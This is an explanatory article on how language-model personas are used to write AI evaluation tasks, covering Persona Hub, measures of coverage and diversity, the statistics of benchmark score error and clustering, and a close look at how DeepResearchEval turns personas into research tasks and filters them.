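# Using Language Model Personas to Write Evaluation Tasks: Coverage, Realism and Narrowness

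## What a persona is and how it is used to write test tasks

In AI testing, a persona is a short description of a person (a role, a background, some interests) that a developer puts in a prompt so that a language model writes as that person would. Developers use personas to produce test tasks in bulk. They tell a model to act as a port manager, then as a hospital pharmacist, then as a few hundred others, and collect the tasks each might give an AI assistant. The method is cheap and the results look varied, but this doesn't show how much of what people ask of AI the tasks cover.

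### One request, three tasks

Suppose a builder wants to test an assistant that can read files and edit spreadsheets, and asks a model for one realistic work task. Here are three invented replies. The first is to the request alone, and the other two are to the same request with a persona added before it.

- **No persona.** Analyse the attached sales data, identify the main trends and summarise them in a one-page report.
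- **Manager of a mid-sized container port.** Two ships arrive at berth 4 within three hours of each other and one crane is out of service until noon. Using the berth schedule and the tide table, find the unloading order that costs least in delay charges, and draft a message to the shipping agents.
- **Hospital pharmacist.** The supplier has cut this week's delivery of an injectable antibiotic by 60%. Using the ward stock list and current prescriptions, work out how long the stock will last, list the patients whose doctors might consider tablets, and draft a note to the wards.

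The personas change the setting, the vocabulary, the files and the consequences of a mistake, but they change the underlying task less. In both expert tasks, the assistant receives some tables, has to work out a reallocation to deal with a shortage, and finishes by writing a message to colleagues, so an assistant that can do one can probably do the other.

A *benchmark* is a set of tasks like these and a rule for scoring the answers. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), a review of 445 language-model benchmarks, adds that the tasks and scoring rule together represent a phenomenon the builder cannot observe directly, such as multi-step mathematical reasoning. The *generator* is the model that writes the tasks, and the *evaluated model* is the model or agent that attempts them. Where no answer key exists, as with the message to the shipping agents, a model called the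 *judge* often scores the output. One model can fill two or all three of these roles.

The *target distribution* is the range of tasks, with their frequencies or importance, that the builder wants the benchmark to represent. Bean and colleagues treat the items in any benchmark as a sample from a much larger set of possible items, so how the builder picks them matters. NIST's *New Report*, a 2026 summary from the US standards agency, makes a related distinction between benchmark accuracy, which is performance on the questions in the test, and generalized accuracy, which is performance across the wider universe of similar questions. Generalized accuracy therefore depends on which questions count as similar. If a generator never writes a certain kind of task, a universe of questions resembling the ones it did write will lack that kind too, and wider error bars will not correct the omission,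 so the builder has to state the target distribution separately from the generated tasks.

*Coverage* is how much of the target distribution the generated tasks reach. *Realism* is whether a real person could plausibly set the task, in that form, with that information. The pharmacist's shortage is plausible, but it is less clear that a pharmacist would give patients' prescriptions to an outside assistant. Coverage and realism are close to two concepts from psychological testing that Bean and colleagues apply to AI. Coverage is close to content validity, which means that a test includes all the important aspects of what it measures, and realism is close to ecological validity, which means that a test bears on real settings. *Redundancy* is how much nominally different tasks test the same thing, as the port task and the pharmacy task largely do.

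Suppose the builder now goes from two personas to two hundred. The generator gives each one a shortage, a couple of tables and a memo to write. A filter model checks whether each task suits its persona, reads clearly and has a solution in the files, and nearly all of them pass. The judge then scores answers against criteria that the generator wrote along with the tasks, and the scores look orderly. But nobody in the set asks for help with a half-remembered song, pastes in a broken script without explanation, or changes their mind in the third message. Such a task set is *self-consistent but narrow*: its personas, tasks, filters and scoring rules agree with one another, but it covers only a small part of the target distribution. More checks of the same sort would not reveal the problem, because each compares the set with itself.

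### Why builders turn to personas

An alternative to personas is to have real port managers and pharmacists write the tasks. Some builders use experts this way, but it is slow. For *ProfBench* (2025), a benchmark of professional tasks, annotators with doctorates, MBAs or equivalent work experience spent around 10 to 20 hours on each task, including writing its 15 to 60 scoring criteria. *SpreadsheetBench 2* (2026) took 20 finance professionals more than 1,500 hours. They began with about 400 candidate tasks and released 321, an average of over four and a half hours of expert time per released task, in a single field. Review takes more time. The 1,320 expert-written tasks in *GDPval* (2025), a benchmark of occupational work, went through an average of five human reviews each. Model-written items were already common before the newest of these projects. Of the benchmarks that Bean and colleagues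 reviewed, from conference papers up to 2024, 43.3% included items that the authors had written by hand and 31.2% included items from a language model.

The simplest way to generate test tasks with a model is to send it the same request repeatedly, but this can produce many near-duplicates. In *Dynamic Context Evolution for Scalable Synthetic Data Generation*, Lingo and Chhajer (2026) asked GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model, for five exam questions in introductory biology and computer science, cleared the conversation, and repeated this 200 times. Of the questions in the last 50 batches, 34% were near-duplicates of questions in the first 50. (Two questions counted as near-duplicates if they scored above 0.85 on a numerical measure of similarity in meaning, where 1 is identical.) The model has no memory of earlier conversations, so nothing steers it away from the questions it is most likely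 to produce.

That 34% is the worst of three results, and it comes from a single run. The figure was 8.4% for creative-writing prompts and 4% for ideas about sustainable packaging, so it depends heavily on the subject. Deleting duplicates also doesn't fully solve the problem. In the packaging experiment, the ideas left after deletion fell into about 9 clusters, compared with 18 when Lingo and Chhajer also rewrote the prompt before each batch to steer the model towards areas that earlier ideas had missed. They did not test personas as such. One of their four rotating prompt strategies is similar, since it asks the model to imagine packaging from a designer in veterinary medicine or textile manufacturing, but they always used it alongside the other three. The experiment does show that something has to differ between one request and the next, which is the need personas are supposed to meet.

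### Persona Hub

Product designers and marketers have written personas, or profiles of typical users, since the 2000s (Batzner, Stocker and colleagues, *Whose Personae?*, 2025). They based the early ones on surveys, interviews and fieldwork. *PersonaEval* (2026) describes how language-model research moved from PersonaChat, a small collection of handwritten profiles from 2018, to synthetic collections with millions of entries or more.

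Persona Hub, from the Chinese company Tencent, is the largest of these and the source of the method in its present form. *Scaling Synthetic Data Creation with 1,000,000,000 Personas* (Ge, Chan et al., 2024) addresses the same problem with repetition. Other researchers had varied their prompts with existing examples, which makes the variety of the output depend on the variety of the examples, or with lists of topics, which someone has to compile. Ge and colleagues observed that adding a persona was enough to change what a model wrote, and that personas, unlike topics, fit almost any request, so they set out to collect as many as they could.

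"Scaling Synthetic Data Creation with 1,000,000,000 Personas" first derives personas from web pages by giving a model a passage of text and asking who would be likely to read, write, like or dislike it. A clinical guideline on injections for children yields a pediatric nurse, and a list of mobile games yields a gaming enthusiast. Detailed passages give detailed personas. For example, a page of a linear algebra textbook produces someone who is reviewing linear independence.

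This method misses people who leave little trace on the web. Ge and colleagues mention children, beggars and behind-the-scenes film crew. To reach them, they gave the model a persona and asked who has a close relationship with that person. For the pediatric nurse, the model produced a chronically ill child, a colleague who supports young patients, and a drug company's representative. They ran six rounds, a reference to the theory that six acquaintances connect any two people on earth.

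Ge and colleagues generated billions of persona descriptions, many of them nearly identical. They removed duplicates in two passes, first by comparing the descriptions' words and then by comparing their meaning through embeddings, which are lists of numbers that place similar texts close together. Both passes used a similarity cut-off of 0.9. After they also removed poor descriptions using simple rules, 1,015,863,523 personas remained.

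Ge and colleagues compare that number with the world's population, of which it is about 13%. Persona Hub's entries are a model's guesses about who might be associated with a web page, and then about who might be connected to those people, rather than a sample of that population. No step in the construction checks the result against a census, employment statistics or records of what people ask AI to do. The entries are also short, since the whole collection comes to roughly ten billion tokens (the word fragments in which models process text), or about ten per persona. Many are similar to one another even after the similarity cut-off of 0.9. For a user who needs only a million personas but wants them to differ strongly, Ge and colleagues suggest discarding everything above 0.5. "One billion" therefore counts descriptions that are distinguishable under a lenient rule, and is a poor measure of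 how many kinds of task the collection can produce.

Most users could not have worked with all one billion personas. The first release held 200,000, along with samples of what the team had made from them, including 50,000 maths problems and 50,000 user requests. In February 2025 the team added 370 million "expert personas".

To use a persona, the builder writes one line, "create a math problem with the following persona", and pastes in the description. For user requests, the builder asks the model to guess what that person might ask an assistant to do. Given a moving company driver, the model wrote a maths problem about whether a truck with a 15-gallon tank, at 20 miles to the gallon, must refuel during deliveries of 50, 70 and 80 miles. For a user request from the same driver, it wrote one asking for step-by-step instructions for getting a grand piano down from a third-floor apartment. The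 request draws on the driver's trade, but the maths problem uses the driver only as a setting and could just as easily have been about a travelling salesman.

Ge and colleagues mainly wanted training data. They had GPT-4 write 1.09 million maths problems, each from a different persona, and trained a small model on nearly all of them. They held out 20,000 as a test and kept the roughly 11,600 on which at least two of three model-written solutions agreed. The small model scored 79.4% on this test and 64.9% on MATH, an established set of competition problems. Ge and colleagues told readers to take the first figure "as a reference only", since the answers were not fully reliable and theirs might be the only model trained on problems of that kind. This caution was justified, because GPT-4 models had written and solved the problems, and agreement between their solutions determined which problems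 stayed in the test.

Evaluation builders later adopted the method with fewer reservations. In *DeepResearchEval* (2026), a test of agents that research questions on the web, a model invents five personas in each of ten fixed domains and then writes four tasks for each persona. *Persona Conditioning as an Assessor-Sensitivity Probe for LLM-Based IR Evaluation* (2026) uses the Persona Hub descriptions for a different purpose, giving them to the judges of search results and leaving the queries unchanged.

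Batzner and colleagues reviewed 63 papers that used personas with language models and found that only 35% discussed whether the personas were representative, while 43% targeted an undifferentiated "general population". Most of those papers concern personalization, robustness or bias, so the figures describe persona research in general, and papers on task writing may do better or worse.

### Writing the task, playing the user, answering the question

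Personas have two uses in AI evaluation besides writing test tasks, and findings about one use cannot be assumed to apply to another.

In conversational benchmarks, a model often plays the user. The task already exists (a customer wants to change a flight, say), and the model acts as the customer while the evaluated model tries to help. Giving the simulated customer a persona changes how the customer talks. *Beyond Cooperative Simulators* (2026), for example, uses personas to make simulated users less clear or less patient without changing the tasks' goals. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared 31 simulators with 451 human participants who played the customer in 165 airline and retail tasks. The simulators were too cooperative, gave all their information at the start, and seldom pushed back when the agent made an error. On a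 100-point index of resemblance to human users, the best simulator scored 76.0, against 92.7 for people compared with other people. Models that play users too neatly may well write tasks too neatly, but Zhou and colleagues did not test that.

The last use of a persona is to tell the model answering a question to be an expert. *Principled Personas* (Luz de Araujo, Röttger and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 9 open-weight models on 27 tasks in factual knowledge, reasoning and mathematics. Expert personas usually helped or made no significant difference, but they sometimes made results worse. One mid-sized model, told to be a specialist in a niche close to the question, got significantly worse on 22% of the tasks and better on half as many. Irrelevant persona details, such as a name or a favourite colour, lowered scores by almost 30 percentage points in the worst case.

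Luz de Araujo and colleagues also compared expert personas in the right field with experts in a neighbouring field and in an unrelated one. In most cases all three performed about the same, and each step closer to the right field raised performance by 0.2 percentage points on average. For anyone who wants expert tasks from a generator, this small gap suggests that a label such as "expert in algebra" does little to bring out a model's knowledge of algebra.

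Two later studies suggest that the label changes how a model writes its answers but doesn't make them more accurate. Hu, Rostami and Thomason (2026), in *Expert Personas Improve LLM Alignment but Damage Accuracy*, found that a minimal expert persona lowered accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, from 71.6% to 68.0%, and a long one to 66.3%. The same kind of prompt improved scores for writing, where format and tone count. Xiao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Persona Prompting Actually Help?*, gave one model 1,140 open-ended questions with and without expert roles. On a five-point scale, their best method of choosing a role raised the judge's rating for depth of expertise from 3.64 to 3.92 and lowered the rating for clarity from 4.90 to 4.55, while accuracy barely changed.

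All three studies tested how models answer questions, mostly using models that are small or old by the standards of late 2026, so applying their results to task writing is an inference. A persona can still help a generator use knowledge that it has but would not have used unprompted. Ge and colleagues found that personas of professional mathematicians led to harder problems with more advanced concepts. But a persona may not give the generator expert knowledge that it lacks, and may well give the task an expert's tone anyway. The pharmacist's task above would read just as convincingly if no ward kept its stock list in that form, or if the tablets were no substitute for the injection. Someone who has worked in a hospital pharmacy would notice such errors, but a filter model with the same gaps in knowledge as the generator might not.

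## The mathematics of coverage: what adding personas can and cannot do

A few lines of probability show how much a longer list of personas can add to a task set. Write z for a persona, t for a task, π(z) for the share of requests that use persona z, and p(t|z) for the chance that the generator writes task t when it has that persona in its prompt. The generated distribution is then a mixture, with the sum running over all personas:

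p(t) = Σ π(z) p(t|z)

The builder sets π by choosing personas and deciding how often to use each one. The p(t|z) depend on the generator. Since p(t) is a weighted average of the p(t|z), it can't exceed the largest of them. Suppose the generator writes a request about a half-remembered song at most once in 10,000 tries with any persona on the list. Then no mix of those personas will make such requests more common than that. If the rate is zero for every persona, it is zero for the whole set, whether the list has 200 entries or a billion.

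### Variety within and between personas

Entropy is the usual measure of variety. Sort the tasks into kinds and let H(T) = −Σ p(t) log p(t), where t now stands for a kind of task. H(T) is zero if all tasks are of one kind, and log n if there are n equally common kinds. It splits exactly into two parts:

H(T) = H(T|Z) + I(T;Z)

H(T|Z) is the average variety among tasks written for a single persona. The mutual information, I(T;Z), measures how much knowing the persona helps predict the kind of task. If the generator writes the same mix of tasks for every persona, I(T;Z) is zero and the whole list gives no more variety than one persona would. Likewise, adding a persona whose tasks follow the existing mix leaves p(t), and therefore H(T), unchanged.

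The split is easier to read after taking exponentials, which turn entropies into numbers of kinds. Suppose a builder has 200 personas, and the generator writes five equally common kinds of task for each. If every persona gets the same five, the set has five kinds. If the personas fall into four equal groups, each with its own five, the set has 20 kinds, the same number that four personas, one from each group, would give. The set would have 1,000 kinds only if no two personas shared any.

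Jalali, Ospanov and colleagues (2024), in *Conditional Vendi Score*, use the same identity to separate the variety due to prompts from the variety due to the model. One of their illustrations compares two sets of pictures from DALL·E 3, an OpenAI image generator. The first set shows many breeds of dog and bird, all from similar prompts, and the second shows the same dog and bird in different scenes, from varied prompts. The second set scores higher on standard diversity measures. Jalali and colleagues did not test persona-written tasks, but the port manager's and the pharmacist's shortages resemble the same dog in two scenes. For those two personas, I(T;Z) is large if a change of setting counts as a new kind of task, and close to zero if only the skill counts.

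### Counting kinds of task

Ecologists used the exponential of entropy before machine learning researchers did, and they call it the effective number of species. *The Vendi Score* (Friedman and Dieng, 2022), which brought it into machine learning, cites Hill (1973) and Jost (2006).

If 200 tasks are split evenly among 20 clusters, H is log 20 and the effective number is 20. If one cluster instead holds half the tasks and the other 19 share the rest evenly, H becomes 0.5 log 2 + 0.5 log 38 and the effective number falls to about 8.7, although all 20 clusters still contain tasks.

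This is one of the Hill numbers, a family of measures that differ in how much weight they give to common types. A plain count of clusters is also a Hill number, and it gives 20 for both sets. The Hill number of order 2, which is one divided by the sum of the squared shares, gives 3.8 for the uneven set. A builder who reports an effective number therefore has to say which version it is.

Hill numbers also require someone to group the items into clusters, and they treat any two clusters as completely different, a limitation that *Cousins Of The Vendi Score* (2023) points out. Friedman and Dieng avoid both problems by starting from a table of similarities between every pair of items. They divide the table by the number of items, take its eigenvalues (which then sum to one, as shares do), and compute the exponential of their entropy. The result is 1 if all n items are identical and n if no two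 are at all similar.

The user still has to choose the similarity function. A function based on vocabulary will place the port task and the pharmacy task far apart, while one based on the steps in a solution will place them close together. Diversity estimates can also depend on sample size. Garg, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *InfoSynth*, estimated the entropy of sets of coding problems from the distances between neighbouring problems. They found that this made larger sets appear artificially less diverse, because neighbours lie closer together in a larger set, so they compared samples of equal size.

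None of these measures uses the target distribution, written q(t) from here on. This is a serious limitation for measuring coverage, because twenty well-separated clusters of spreadsheet tasks get the same effective number as twenty clusters spread across everything people ask of AI. Friedman and Dieng present it as an advantage, since their score works where no reference data exist.

### What a filter can change

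Let a(t) be the chance that a filter accepts task t. The distribution after filtering is

p′(t) = p(t) a(t) / Σ p(t) a(t)

A filter that only accepts or rejects tasks cannot add a missing kind of task, because p′(t) is zero wherever p(t) is zero. It can change the proportions, which is sometimes useful. In the uneven set above, deleting 95 of the 100 tasks in the big cluster would leave about five in each of the 20 clusters and raise the effective number from 8.7 to almost 20, but it would add no new kinds of task.

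Agreement between the generator and the filter is not evidence of coverage, because the pass rate, Σ p(t) a(t), averages only over tasks that the generator writes. A set with a 98% pass rate could cover 5% of the target distribution or all of it.

A filter can also make a set narrower. In *CasualSynth*, Cheng, Dai and colleagues (2026) had language models turn specified facts into synthetic records such as clinical notes. The models tend to fail on rare or counter-intuitive combinations, such as a high income with low spending, so discarding the failures removes rare cases disproportionately. Garg and colleagues, working on test tasks without personas, found that filtering and post-processing made their coding problems less novel than the initial batch. They attribute this to novel problems being harder for the model to solve. A persona pipeline that keeps only tasks its own model can solve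 probably has the same bias.

The remedy in *CasualSynth* is to keep the specification when a record fails, tell the model what went wrong, and have it try again. This does more than accept or reject records, because the feedback changes what the model writes next. Yi, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification*, show that accept-or-reject decisions from a better-informed verifier can improve a generative model. This is consistent with the argument here because the model trains on the accepted examples before generating again, so p itself changes from round to round. Over many rounds, the model converges on the verifier's judgments, including its errors.

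### The error in a model's score

How far off is a benchmark score if p differs from q? Let s(t) be the evaluated model's expected score on task t. The benchmark estimates Σ p(t) s(t), and the builder wants Σ q(t) s(t). Define w(t) = p(t)/q(t), which is 2 for a task twice as common in the benchmark as in the target distribution and 0 for a missing one. Assume for now that every generated task is possible under q. Then Σ p(t) s(t) equals the average of w × s under q, and the average of w under q is 1. Subtracting gives

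error = average of (w × s) − (average of w) × (average of s) = Cov_q(w, s)

So over-representation distorts the score only to the extent that it correlates with performance. The score is too high if the generator produces too many of the tasks that the evaluated model does well on, but even a very lopsided benchmark gives the right average if over-representation is unrelated to performance.

Survey statisticians use the same identity for samples of people. Meng (2018), in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, writes the error of a sample average as the product of three terms: the correlation between being recorded and the answer given, a term for the fraction of the population recorded, and the spread of the answers. The identity is algebraic, so it holds however the sample arose. From polling before the 2016 US election, Meng estimated a correlation of about −0.005 between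 voting for Donald Trump and reporting it in a survey. Even with a correlation that small, answers from 1% of eligible voters, around 2.3 million people, were about as accurate as a random sample of 400.

For a benchmark, the corresponding product is the correlation between w and s, times the standard deviation of w, times the standard deviation of s. The product doesn't include the number of tasks, so going from 200 tasks to 20,000 with the same personas and generator shrinks the error bars but leaves this error unchanged.

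Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a benchmark covers 30% of the target distribution in the right proportions and misses the other 70%. A model scores 80 on the covered part and would score 60 on the rest. Its true average is 66, so the benchmark overstates it by 14 points. In general, the error is the missing share times the difference between the two scores. Neither the missing share nor the difference can be determined by analyzing the generated tasks.

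Some generated tasks are ones that no user would set, which means that q(t) = 0 and w is undefined. Let u be their share of the benchmark, s₀ the model's average score on them, and μ its true average under q. Calculating w only for the remaining tasks, where its average is now 1 − u, gives

error = Cov_q(w, s) + u (s₀ − μ)

A correct average score is weak evidence that a task set is sound, because the effects of different defects can cancel. Suppose 10% of tasks are unrealistic, the model scores 40 on them, and its true average is 70. These tasks lower the benchmark score by 3 points. If the generator also favours easy tasks and the covariance is +3, the two errors cancel and the score is exactly right. Removing the unrealistic tasks would then make the score less accurate.

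### When rankings survive

Benchmark users often care more about which model is better than about the scores themselves. Let d(t) be model A's score on task t minus model B's. The error in the measured gap is Cov_q(w, d), plus the corresponding term for unrealistic tasks. If A is ahead by the same amount on every task, d is constant, the covariance is zero, and even a narrow benchmark gives the right gap. Both models could score 20 points lower on the missing tasks without affecting the comparison. The benchmark reverses the true ranking only when the error is larger than the true gap and has the opposite sign. This requires the models to have different strengths and the benchmark to favour one model's strengths over the other's.

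Here is an invented example with three domains.

| | Domain 1 | Domain 2 | Domain 3 | Equal weights | Weights 0.6, 0.2, 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 80 | 50 | 50 | 60 | 68 |
| Model B | 60 | 60 | 65 | 61.7 | 61 |

With equal weights, B leads by 1.7 points. If 60% of real use falls in domain 1, A leads by 7 points. The benchmark gap is then off by 8.7 points, even though every score in the table is correct.

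Ailem, Marazopoulou and colleagues (2024), in *Examining the robustness of LLM evaluation to the distributional assumptions of benchmarks*, found shifts of this kind in practice. Changing the weights of prompts in four established benchmarks changed scores by up to 10% and moved models by up to 5 places in a ranking of 14. The models were of the GPT-4 generation or older, and the weights were based on clusters of similar prompts or drawn at random. The study shows that rankings can be sensitive to weights, but it doesn't establish which ranking was right.

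In *Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty*, Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026) give a condition under which a benchmark cannot reverse the order of two models. They place tasks on a scale from 0 (easiest) to 1 (hardest). Let W be the average distance that tasks would have to move along this scale for the benchmark's mix to match the target's, and let L be the steepest rate at which the gap between the two models changes along it. The measured gap is off by at most L × W. With L = 0.4 and W = 0.1, the error is at most 4 percentage points, so a model with a true lead of 5 points still scores higher on the benchmark.

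They also prove that if a model improves only within a range of difficulty where the benchmark has no tasks, the improvement can go undetected however often anyone repeats the test. Of the 25 benchmarks they examined, 8 had a gap like this covering at least a tenth of the whole scale.

This work concerns difficulty, and its reassuring result, the bound, is hard to extend to kinds of task. The bound relies on models performing similarly at neighbouring levels of difficulty, so that scores on the tasks in a benchmark are informative about nearby tasks it lacks. Kinds of task have no natural order, so it isn't clear which tasks are close to a request about a half-remembered song, or whether scores on them would predict much. The result about holes doesn't depend on this similarity, so a benchmark without song requests can still miss any progress on them.

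### Correcting the weights

If the builder knows the real share of each domain, the simplest repair is to reweight. Kim and Wang (2018) describe the method for surveys in *Sampling techniques for big data analysis in finite population inference*. Each observation gets a weight equal to its group's share of the population divided by the group's share of the sample. In the example above, each task in domain 1 would get a weight of 0.6 ÷ 0.333, or 1.8. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) proposes that benchmarks publish a score weighted by how often each kind of task occurs in use, alongside the ordinary average. One of its examples is BIG-bench, whose 204 tasks are varied by design, so their plain average does not describe typical use.

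According to Kim and Wang, reweighting needs information about the population from outside the sample, and every part of the population must have had some chance of being sampled. *Conditional Evaluation of Language Models with Cheap Auxiliary Signals* (2026) has the same second condition for language models, requiring the deployment distribution to lie within what the benchmark covers. If the generator had written nothing for domain 1, A would score 50 and B 62.5, and no weighting of the other two domains could recover A's lead. Domain weights also do not fix narrowness within a domain. If all the pharmacy tasks are about shortages, giving pharmacy its true share only makes shortages count for more.

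### How many independent tasks there are

Adding more tasks does not reduce the errors discussed so far. It does reduce ordinary sampling error, but by less than the task count suggests when tasks come in groups. When questions come in clusters, such as several about one passage of text, *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommends clustered standard errors, which add to the usual variance a term for every pair of scores within a cluster.

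Tasks written for the same persona form such a cluster. With n tasks in equal clusters of m, and a correlation of ρ between scores in the same cluster, Miller's formula reduces to the usual variance multiplied by 1 + (m − 1)ρ. The set is therefore worth

n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent tasks. For an invented set of 50 personas with four tasks each and a correlation of 0.3, that is 200 ÷ 1.9, or about 105. If the evaluated model passes 60% of the tasks, the standard error is 4.8 points instead of the 3.5 that a calculation ignoring clusters would give. Writing more tasks for the same 50 personas soon stops helping, since the effective number can never exceed 50 ÷ 0.3, or about 167. New personas are a better use of the money, provided that their tasks are really different.

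Corrections of this size occur in real benchmarks. Using results from Anthropic's models, Miller found that accounting for clustering multiplied the standard error by 1.10 on RACE-H and 3.05 on DROP, both reading-comprehension tests, and by 1.88 on MGSM, which has the same mathematics questions in several languages. A factor of 3.05 means that the questions provide about as much information as one-ninth as many independent questions. Many evaluations are still published without error bars, according to *evalci* (2026), which introduces software for calculating them.

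To compare two models on the same tasks, Miller recommends taking the difference between their scores on each task. This usually gives a smaller standard error, because the same questions tend to be hard for both models. The relevant ρ is then the correlation between those differences, which may be higher or lower than the correlation between the scores.

The figure of 105 assumes that tasks from different personas are independent, but the port and pharmacy tasks suggest they are not. The real clusters may be types of task. If one type makes up half of the 200 tasks and 19 others share the rest, a correlation of 0.3 within each type leaves the equivalent of only about 12 independent tasks. A builder should therefore calculate the standard error twice, clustering once by persona and once by type of task, and report the larger result. Even that leaves out anything common to the whole set, such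 as a habit of the generator that affects every task.

### Choosing the target distribution

Every formula for score error above contains q. A builder can estimate p by generating more tasks, but estimating q requires outside evidence, such as usage records, and a decision about whose use matters and for what purpose. Ailem and colleagues hold that no distribution is universally correct, because the right one depends on the application. A shipping company and a hospital can reasonably want different weights for the same tasks. Frequency may also be the wrong basis for these weights. Questions about dangerous doses might make up one request in 100,000 and still deserve a tenth of the benchmark.

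A domain quota contains a judgement about q even when every domain gets the same number of personas, because someone has to draw the domain boundaries. In the three-domain example, B led by 1.7 points with equal weights. If domain 1 is split into two domains on which the models score the same as before, and the four domains are weighted equally, A leads by 65 to 61.25, although the models and tasks are unchanged. For difficulty, by contrast, a theorem by Sun and colleagues supports equal weights. If the location of the difference between two models on the difficulty scale is completely unknown, a uniform spread over the scale is the only target that protects against the worst case.

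A builder who cannot settle q can still report how much the comparison between models depends on it. In the three-domain example, A and B tie when domain 1 has a weight of about 38% and the rest is split evenly between domains 2 and 3. A reader choosing between them then only has to judge whether domain 1 makes up more or less than 38% of their own work, which is far easier than specifying the whole distribution.

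## Published benchmarks: how personas become tasks and how domains are balanced

Builders of published benchmarks seldom write down a target distribution. Their choice of domains, prompts and filters determines how much of each kind of task the benchmark contains. *DeepResearchEval* is a good example because it publishes the prompts for every stage of task writing.

### From ten domains to fifty personas

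*DeepResearchEval* tests "deep research" agents, which search the web repeatedly and write long reports. The team, from Shanda Group and Nanyang Technological University, didn't want to rely on experts to write the tasks, partly because experts write mainly about what they know and their fixed set of tasks goes out of date.

The team began with ten domains: transportation, politics, finance and business, history, software development, industrial, sports and fitness, health, science and technology, and education and jobs. They chose these from a taxonomy that Wettig and colleagues published in 2025 to organize the web pages in language models' training data. The categories therefore describe what people publish on the web, which may differ from what they ask a research agent. There is no domain for law, travel, food, entertainment or home life. Questions on these subjects can still appear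 under other domains, as one about plant-based meat did under health, but nothing ensures that they will. The team also notes that the tasks and their sources are in English.

For each domain, the team told GPT-5-mini to "generate 5 distinct personas", who could be experts or "ordinary individuals" such as students and hobbyists. Each persona has a name, a role, an affiliation, a subdomain and a background of 100 to 150 words, far more than the roughly ten tokens in a typical Persona Hub entry. The model writes all five in one reply, so it can avoid repeating itself within a domain, but nothing comparable prevents repetition across domains.

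This matters because three of the prompt's four sample subdomains concern AI (AI development tools, large language models, and machine learning in general), and the fourth is professional sports. Samples can steer what a model writes. Software development is also a separate domain from science and technology, so AI specialists could take up places in both.

### What the prompt adds to the persona

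One of the 50 personas is Ethan Kim, an engineer who works on the industrial internet of things (sensors and other networked devices in factories). Kim has degrees in electrical engineering and embedded systems and joined a start-up that builds gateways for these sensors. An engineer like Kim might want to know which wireless standard works best on a noisy factory floor, or why a competitor's gateway keeps failing certification.

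The published task is instead to analyze how American and European export controls on semiconductors, and China's response, affected the supply, prices and range of vendors for this kind of hardware between January 2024 and August 2025. The report must include quantitative scenarios, a ranking of vendors by risk and a plan for reducing the risks.

Most of Kim's task comes from the task-writing prompt. The team asked for four tasks per persona, each 10 to 50 words long with clear deliverables. Each had to require at least two rounds of search and several kinds of credible source. They wanted explicit time limits in 70% of the tasks and gave three samples, one of which, "from January 2024 to August 2025", appears word for word in Kim's task. They recommended current controversies, such as semiconductor export bans, and encouraged forecasts and comparisons between countries. Only the type of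 hardware comes from Kim's persona. The task doesn't draw on Kim's degrees or start-up, and it would suit an energy analyst equally well if the hardware were changed to solar inverters.

Two other tasks that the team published have the same structure.

| Domain | Subject | Places | Period | Deliverables |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Industrial | Export controls and factory hardware | US, EU, China | January 2024 to August 2025 | Scenarios, vendor ranking, plan to reduce risks |
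| Transportation | E-scooter rules and injuries | US, EU, China | January 2023 to August 2025 | Policy recommendations, five safety metrics, data sources |
| Health | Nutrition and additives in plant-based meat | US, EU | As of 15 August 2025 | Comparison tables, public-health recommendations |

All three tasks open with an instruction to analyse, compare or assess, then continue after a semicolon with the word "deliver". They also require much the same procedure, in which an agent gathers figures for two or three jurisdictions, compares them and makes recommendations based on the comparison. The personas therefore add variety in topic but little in research procedure. The team chose these three examples as illustrations, so they can't show how common the pattern is among the final 100 tasks. It is probably common, though, because GPT-5-mini received the same list of requirements for every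 persona.

The sample requests in the prompt are more varied than these three tasks. One comes from a parent whose son is unsure what to study and where to apply. It is 100 words long, twice the permitted length, and ends with a request for application fees and deadlines. Another is a 13-word question about the investment philosophies of Duan Yongping, Warren Buffett and Charlie Munger, with no date and no deliverable. A third is about two protocols for AI agents. The fourth is about how debates on regulating stablecoins (cryptocurrencies tied to an ordinary currency) developed in the US, the EU and Asia in May 2025, and what the effects might be by 2026. The published tasks most resemble the stablecoin question, which also best fits the written requirements.

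The requirements help with scoring because a time limit settles which facts count as current and a list of deliverables gives the judge specific items to check. A builder could keep these benefits and lose less variety by changing the requirements from task to task. For example, one persona's task might require a comparison between countries, and another's a decision between two products.

### What the filters check

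The 200 candidate tasks go through two filters, both of which use GPT-5-mini, the model that wrote the personas and the tasks.

The qualification filter is meant to keep only tasks that need deep research. GPT-5-mini, which also wrote the tasks, gives a verdict on each one with a confidence from 0 to 1, and the team keeps only tasks above 0.7. This self-reported confidence may not match how often the verdicts are right. To qualify, a task must need recent information, several credible sources and investigation from several angles, and its complexity must suit the persona. These criteria largely repeat the instructions GPT-5-mini was given for writing the task. When judging a task, it also receives the note it wrote as generator, which explains the task's main challenges and why it needs deep search.

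For the search-necessity filter, GPT-5-mini answers each task without web access. A separate call grades the answer on accuracy, completeness, depth, timeliness, professionalism and structure, and the team drops any task whose answer scores well. The idea is sound, since a question that a model can answer from memory is a poor test of research, but the time limits make the result rather predictable. A model whose training data end before August 2025 cannot fully cover events up to that date, so a task with that time limit is likely to pass even if the research is routine. The question about Buffett and Munger would probably fail the filter.

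The grader's instructions may also favour keeping tasks. Their reply template contains sample values (low overall quality, a quality score of 0.3, and a verdict that the task requires search), and a grader that stays close to these values will keep the task.

The filters removed 45 of the 200 candidates. Seven experts with doctorates then reviewed the other 155, and the team used human rankings to cut the set to 100, mainly to limit the cost of testing. The equal quotas of 20 per domain apply to the original 200 candidates, and the team describes no step that restores the balance after filtering and selection. History is probably the domain most at risk of being underrepresented, because the qualification filter favours tasks that need information from 2023 or later, and many good history questions do not need it.

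The task-writing prompt also influences the scoring. The judge, Gemini 2.5 Pro, reads each task and adds one to three scoring dimensions to a fixed set of four. For the e-scooter task, it added "Policy Pragmatism", "Comparative Synthesis" and "Metric Utility", which reward practical recommendations, a well-organized comparison of the three jurisdictions, and usable safety metrics. The task required all three because the prompt had called for comparisons and deliverables. The judge's instructions do not include the persona, so it has no basis for rewarding a report on export controls that suits an engineer at a small company over one that suits a trade ministry.

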